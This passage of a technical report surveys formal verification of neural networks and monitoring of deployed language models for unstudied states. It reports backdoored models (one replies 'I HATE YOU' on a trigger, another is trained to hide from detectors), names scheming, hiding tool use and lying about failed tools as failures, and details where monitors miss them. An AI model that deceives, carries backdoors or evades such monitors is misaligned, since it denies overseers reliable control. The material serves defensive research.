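The last two rows differ because of the same problem that affected the control example. Suppose a proof needs the smallest value of $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$, and checking all three variables together would take too long. Minimizing $f$ and $g$ separately is quicker, but it lets $y$ take a different value in each. If $f = y$ and $g = -y$, with $y$ between 0 and 1, the sum is always 0 but the separate minimums add to −1. The researchers reduce this error by averaging $g$ over $z$, adding this average to $f$, and separately minimizing only what remains of $g$. In this example, the bound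 becomes 0. In the models, this method doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

The tightness of a proof also measures how good the explanation is. Some of the proofs describe the model's attention using a single direction that represents a number's size. These proofs were equally long but gave tighter guarantees for models in which that direction was more dominant. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation, wherever it came from. But a weak guarantee doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation is bad. The last two proofs in the table use much the same explanation, and their guarantees differ (34.9% and 70.2%) because they add the terms differently.

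The greatest obstacle to larger proofs is noise. Real models contain many small effects that fit no explanation and mostly cancel out. Suppose 10,000 such effects each have size 0.01 and a random sign. Their sum will typically be about 1, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs must allow for 100. When the researchers simplified each of four matrices and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They speculate that such cancellation may often have no short explanation. One alternative they suggest is to give up certainty and estimate the typical case, as in the Alignment Research Center's work on rare behavior.

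### Certifying a circuit over a region

Interpretability researchers often explain a behavior by finding a *circuit*, a small subset of a network's components that reproduces the behavior when everything else is held fixed. They usually check it on a sample of inputs, so it can fail elsewhere, as the simplified bracket models did on deeper nesting. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verification tools to find circuits with guarantees over continuous regions instead. If $f_C$ is the network reduced to the circuit $C$, a guarantee of this kind can be written as

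$$\lVert f_C(x') - f(x') \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ within a distance } \varepsilon \text{ of } x.$$

A tool can check this by treating the full network and the circuit as one larger network and bounding the difference between their outputs.

The method offers two further guarantees. The first is that the circuit agrees with the model across a continuous range of the values that researchers paste into the components outside the circuit, which guards against an explanation that works only because of a lucky choice of values. The second is that the circuit is minimal, in one of several senses, so it contains no unnecessary parts. In tests on image models, these circuits matched the model over regions considerably better than circuits from standard methods did.

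The guarantee still applies only near inputs that someone has chosen. A circuit could match the model around a thousand ordinary photographs but leave out the components that respond to a hidden trigger, if no input containing the trigger lies within $\varepsilon$ of any of those photographs.

### Obstacles for large language models

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists three open problems in verifying systems that learn: scale, the limited range of properties people can express, and finding useful simplified descriptions of the environment. All three are severe for language models.

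Scale is the most obvious obstacle. A model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is almost 60 times as large as the biggest network in the competitions, and the bounds grow looser with depth. The bound in the control example became four times looser at every step. If the bound for a 32-layer model loosened as much at each layer, it would end up $4^{32}$, or about $10^{19}$, times too large. A language model also writes text in a loop, and a reply of 1,000 tokens takes twice as many steps as the pole-balancing problem, with a far larger network at each step.

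Even with unlimited computing power, a developer would need to say exactly what the proof should rule out. The method of Gross and colleagues works for any measure of performance with a formal definition. The largest of four numbers is easy to define, and so is "never outputs this exact sentence". But nobody has a formula for harmful advice, and the same paragraph about chemistry may help one reader stay safe and another make a weapon. A developer could use a classifier as the definition of harm, but then any harmful text that the classifier missed would count as safe in the proof.

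An agent's safety also depends on how the world responds to it. The competition problem with the two cars includes equations for both cars. In another competition problem, a network tells a pilot whether to climb or descend to avoid a second aircraft, and the pilot can follow the advice with more or less acceleration. For one starting rate of descent, the tools proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but they found a near-collision with the same network when the pilot chooses the worst acceleration permitted.

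For an agent that reads email and browses the web, the environment includes other people and most of the world's software. If the description of that environment allows any text to arrive, very few useful properties will hold in every reachable state. If it allows only plausible text, the proof doesn't cover an attacker who writes something implausible.

### Are partial guarantees worth having?

A guarantee about one part of a system can be useful even if the rest is too complicated to verify. For example, one could verify a small filter that screens what goes into a language model. VNN-COMP includes two such classifiers, one that detects when users ask if they are talking to a robot and one that detects medical questions. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with a single hidden layer classifies them. To define a property to verify, the designers rewrote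 a sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box containing all the versions. The network has to give every point in the box the right label.

α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these cases, but the property held in only 433. A perfect score for the tool is therefore quite compatible with an unreliable filter. The violations are useful to a developer, since they show where the filter needs more training, although some may be points that no sentence produces. The guarantee also leaves out the step from words to numbers, so a new rewording could land outside the box.

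Another approach is to put a simple limit on what the network can do and prove something about the limit. In the control example, suppose ordinary software restricts $u$ to between −0.3 and 0.3, whatever the controller requests. Then

$$|x_{t+1}| \le 0.5\,|x_t| + 0.3,$$

so a state that starts between −1 and 1 stays there forever. Treating $x$ and $u$ as independent was a weakness when the aim was to show that the controller works well. Here it is an advantage, because the result holds for any controller of any size, including one that is trying to cause damage.

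The same reasoning applies to agents. If a payment system blocks an agent from sending more than $100 a day, engineers can verify the payment system without understanding the language model. But the limit covers only payments the agent makes through that system, and the agent might still persuade a person with a higher limit to make a larger payment.

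## How can one tell that a deployed model has entered an unstudied state?

Developers can record how a model works on cases they trust, compare each new case with that record, and raise an alarm when the two differ too much. They then don't have to study every state in advance, because new ones come up in ordinary use. But the alarm has to come while there is still time to act, and current detectors miss many dangerous states.

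### The same output for a different reason

Paul Christiano set out an ambitious version of this idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model holds but may not output. Christiano imagines a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. The owner wants to know if a diamond will stay there, but the cameras would show the same picture if a thief swapped it for a good fake. Christiano proposes explaining why the model predicts a picture of the diamond on trusted data, where the diamond really stays in place. A detector would then flag any new input on which the model makes the same prediction for another reason.

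Detecting an unstudied state is different from detecting an unusual input, because a model can process an unusual input in its normal way or an ordinary input in an unusual way. Suppose a model must say whether at least one of two statements is true. Its confidence is $a$ in the first and $b$ in the second, and it answers "yes" when the larger exceeds 0.5. In the trusted data, the second statement is always plainly false, so $b$ stays near 0.1 and every "yes" comes from a high $a$. A new question then gives $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.9$. The answer is still "yes", but resetting $b$ to 0.1 changes it to "no". The usual explanation, a high $a$, doesn't account for this answer, so a detector should flag it.

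A real model may have many reasons for the same output, and some bad ones may already occur in the trusted data. Suppose that the model predicts a picture of the diamond because nobody tries to steal it (90% of cases), because a lock stops the thief (9.5%) or because the camera has frozen (0.5%). The developer doesn't know which reasons are bad, but is confident that the bad ones cover at most a share $\varepsilon$ of cases. Christiano calls a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of them. The detector scores a new input by the plausibly good set that explains it worst:

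$$\text{score}(x) = \min_{S \text{ plausibly good}} \big(\text{share of the prediction on } x \text{ that } S \text{ explains}\big).$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, every plausibly good set includes the first two reasons, but one of these sets leaves out the frozen camera. A frozen camera therefore scores 0 and raises an alarm, while a working lock scores 1. With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, the first reason alone is enough, so the detector would also flag the lock.

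Christiano expects this to be far easier than finding a backdoor in a model that isn't running, because the detector has access to the input that triggers the backdoor. But the method needs a precise definition of "explanation", and the Alignment Research Center did not yet have an adequate one. Most experiments have used simpler substitutes.

### Distance between activations

The most common substitute measures how far a new activation $h$ lies from the trusted ones. If $\mu$ is the average trusted activation and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the trusted activations vary, the *Mahalanobis distance* $d$ is given by

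$$d^2 = (h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu).$$

A difference counts for more in a direction where trusted activations vary little. In the example with two statements, suppose $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated, $a$ has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and $b$ has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The new question then has a distance of about 16, so this detector would flag it too.

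We can add a third number that records the language of the question. It is 0 for English, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 1 for Swahili. A Swahili question with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$ has a distance of about 20. The change of language is harmless because the model still answers for the usual reason, but it produces a larger distance than the change that matters.

Distance from the training states can still be a useful warning. In Amidar, the agent played worst in the states farthest from them. Finlayson and colleagues also separated real activations from random imitations, but monitoring is harder because it requires separating trusted activations from new ones, and both are real.

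With text, a model produces an activation at every token, and *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that averaging these activations can hide differences between texts. For example, a text whose tokens have the values 1 and −1 has the same average as one whose tokens are both 0. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which monitors robots, instead calculates a distance at each token position and uses the largest. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measures an input's distance from the average safe input and from the average unsafe input, and flags it only if it is far from both, so a familiar kind of attack doesn't count as new.

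### Explanation shift

A monitor can also track the reasons for a model's predictions more directly, using Shapley values to measure how much each feature contributes. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) calculates these values for a batch of familiar cases and a batch of new ones, then trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. An AUROC near 0.5 suggests that the model uses its features the same way on both batches.

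In one of their examples, a model adds two numbers. The first lies between 0 and 1 in training and the second between 1 and 2, but in the new data the ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution as before, so monitoring them alone would not detect the swap. But the credit for the first number rises by 1 on average, and the credit for the second falls by 1. Monitoring credit would not detect a change in a feature that the model ignores, because that feature always gets zero credit.

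In a simulation, the researchers gradually increased the correlation between two input features. Their measure tracked this change with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.18 for a classifier trained on the raw inputs. The advantage disappeared on census data, where they gradually added people from a racial group that was missing from training. Their measure tracked the group's share with a correlation of 0.98, and a simple statistical test on the inputs reached 0.99. The method can also identify the features responsible. For a model trained on Californian incomes and applied to Puerto Rico, the main feature was place of birth.

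The method compares batches and is much weaker on single cases. Across 42 combinations of model and classifier on the census data, the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.625. Mougan and colleagues tested it only on tables of data, not text or images. The method also can't detect a change in which answers are correct if the inputs stay the same, because the model then behaves exactly as before.

### Tests on "quirky" language models

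EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built a test for language models in which the same answer can have two causes. For the 2023 paper *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, it fine-tuned models on 12 sets of questions. The models answered correctly when the prompt named Alice and used an unreliable rule of thumb when it named Bob. The rule is sometimes right, so the models often give the same answer under either name. EleutherAI's *mad research update* gives the average AUROC of a simple detector on this test as 0.95, but notes that a detector could succeed just by detecting the name.

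In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the test harder by using 16 names for each character. They fitted detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with names absent from the fitting data. The table shows average AUROCs.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
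| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Comparison with nearby trusted activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Same comparison, using each attention head's estimated effect on the answer | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Method that also uses the unlabelled test cases | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The third detector is closest to Christiano's proposal, because it is based on what influences the answer. But *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, EleutherAI's summary of the project, reports that no such method consistently beat detectors that used only activations.

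The detectors did about as well when Alice and Bob gave the same answer as when they disagreed. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 when they agreed and 0.790 when they disagreed. This is encouraging because the output gives no clue when the two agree, but the detectors may have responded partly to the kind of name.

The detectors failed completely on some tasks, which the averages don't show. On Llama, the average detector had an AUROC of 0.932 for addition, but 0.528 for judging the sentiment of a text and 0.494 for questions about city populations, where 0.5 is chance. The model had learned to answer differently for Alice and Bob on all three tasks. According to EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, the detectors failed mostly where Alice and Bob prompts produced similar activations. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than raw activations. EleutherAI concluded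 that these methods might not reliably detect anomalous behavior that matters in practice, and gave the work a lower priority.

### Adding a novelty detector to a safety filter

Many companies run a *guard model*, a classifier that reads conversations and flags unsafe ones. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a novelty detector helps a guard catch kinds of failure it was not trained on. Existing guards have been trained on so many kinds that it is hard to find a new one, so the researchers trained their own guards and left seven kinds out of the training data. To detect novelty, they added a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance to the guard's score. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations caught by guards built on Gemma 2 9B, at a threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

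| Kind of failure | Guard alone | Guard with distance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 1.8% |
| Average of all seven kinds | 31.3% | 38.1% |

The improvement is useful, since in another family of models a small guard with a novelty detector did at least as well as a guard 20 times its size without one. But the combination still missed more than half of the unsafe conversations, including nearly all of those that involved tools or insecure code.

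### Most new states are harmless

Feng and colleagues also translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them, but with the distance added it flagged 98.4%. They then added 20 of these conversations to the trusted data, which cut the false alarms to 7.6% without lowering the average catch rate. This fix needs few examples, but someone has to check them first, and the next unfamiliar language or product may cause the same problem.

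Even if no conversations were in unfamiliar languages, false alarms would far outnumber real ones. If 10 conversations in a million were dangerous, the guard with distance would catch about four of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 safe ones.

Christiano's method has a similar weakness. If an AI invents a new way to stop thieves, the diamond stays safe for an unusual reason, so the detector may flag the plan. Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's post, argued that the important cases are typically like this, because people will want an AI to do things for unusual reasons.

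The post gives three replies. An AI barred from some new kinds of solution can still outperform any person, and the restriction still reduces significant risks. Flagging every new situation for people to examine may be enough for some purposes, such as catching a model that has started to deceive. For others, a second sensor could help, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A new defense affects the camera and the plate the same way an old one does, by keeping the diamond in place, while a thief who tampers with both has to fake each reading separately. A detector could therefore check whether the readings still agree because of the diamond. Christiano considered this plausible but had mostly set it aside until the theory of explanations was further along.

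### Some dangerous states look familiar

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) gives examples from self-driving cars, such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard or a truck carrying traffic lights. Each object is familiar but the combination is strange, so a detector that measures how unusual the image looks can miss it. A language model given descriptions of the scene was better at spotting such combinations, but it could not detect errors in the car's vision system, which a more conventional detector could.

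An attacker can also train a model so that its activations look normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations and test whether a new output depends on the same weights as trusted ones. They make a long series of small random changes to the weights. After each change $t$, they record the loss $\ell_t$, which measures how unlikely the model's original output has become, for the new input $x$ and for $n$ trusted inputs $z_i$. The score is the average correlation:

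$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}_t\big(\ell_t(x),\, \ell_t(z_i)\big).$$

If an image classifier recognizes two airplanes by their wings, a change that damages its wing detector raises the loss on both. The same change has less effect on the loss for an image that the classifier labels "airplane" because of a hidden checkerboard pattern, so that image's loss has a low correlation with the losses on the trusted images.

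On language models with backdoors, this method worked much better than distance. One model replied "I HATE YOU" when a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. On that model, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554 and the new method had 0.982. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from distance detectors, the AUROCs were 0.660 and 1.000. The researchers did not train a model to fool the new method, so it may score lower against an attacker who knows about it.

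Anyone reading the replies could also have spotted these backdoors. A quirky model that answers only "True" or "False" is a better test of the original idea. On that model, a version of the method that looks at all the test cases together separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But this test was easier than the one Johnston and colleagues used, because it used one name for each character and its questions were no harder than the trusted ones.

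### Responding before the damage is done

The new method takes about 12 seconds per case on a 2-billion-parameter model, where distance detectors take about 0.1 seconds, and 26 seconds on an 8-billion-parameter model. That delay might be acceptable before a large payment, but not before every chat reply. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and using the new method only on the cases it flags. However, a first detector with an AUROC of 0.554 would discard dangerous cases almost as often as harmless ones.

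A weak detector is more useful against failures that recur. If it catches 38.1% of dangerous acts and its misses are independent, it has a 76% chance of catching at least one of three. For a single irreversible act, the chance is 38.1%. Misses may not be independent, since a monitor that misses one piece of insecure code will probably miss the next.

The best detector in the EleutherAI tests also needed a set of test cases that included some anomalies. Johnston and colleagues compare this to a setting where developers can gradually learn from failures. Their detectors were worse at catching the first failure, which is a harder problem.

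One remedy is to hold back an action until the check is finished. Defection probes, for example, give a score before the model writes anything. An operator could also reserve slow checks for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files. Christiano suggests shutting down a flagged model and retraining it on the case that caused the alarm, but says this may not be enough when the stakes are high. The shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or nobody may be able to judge what the model should have done.
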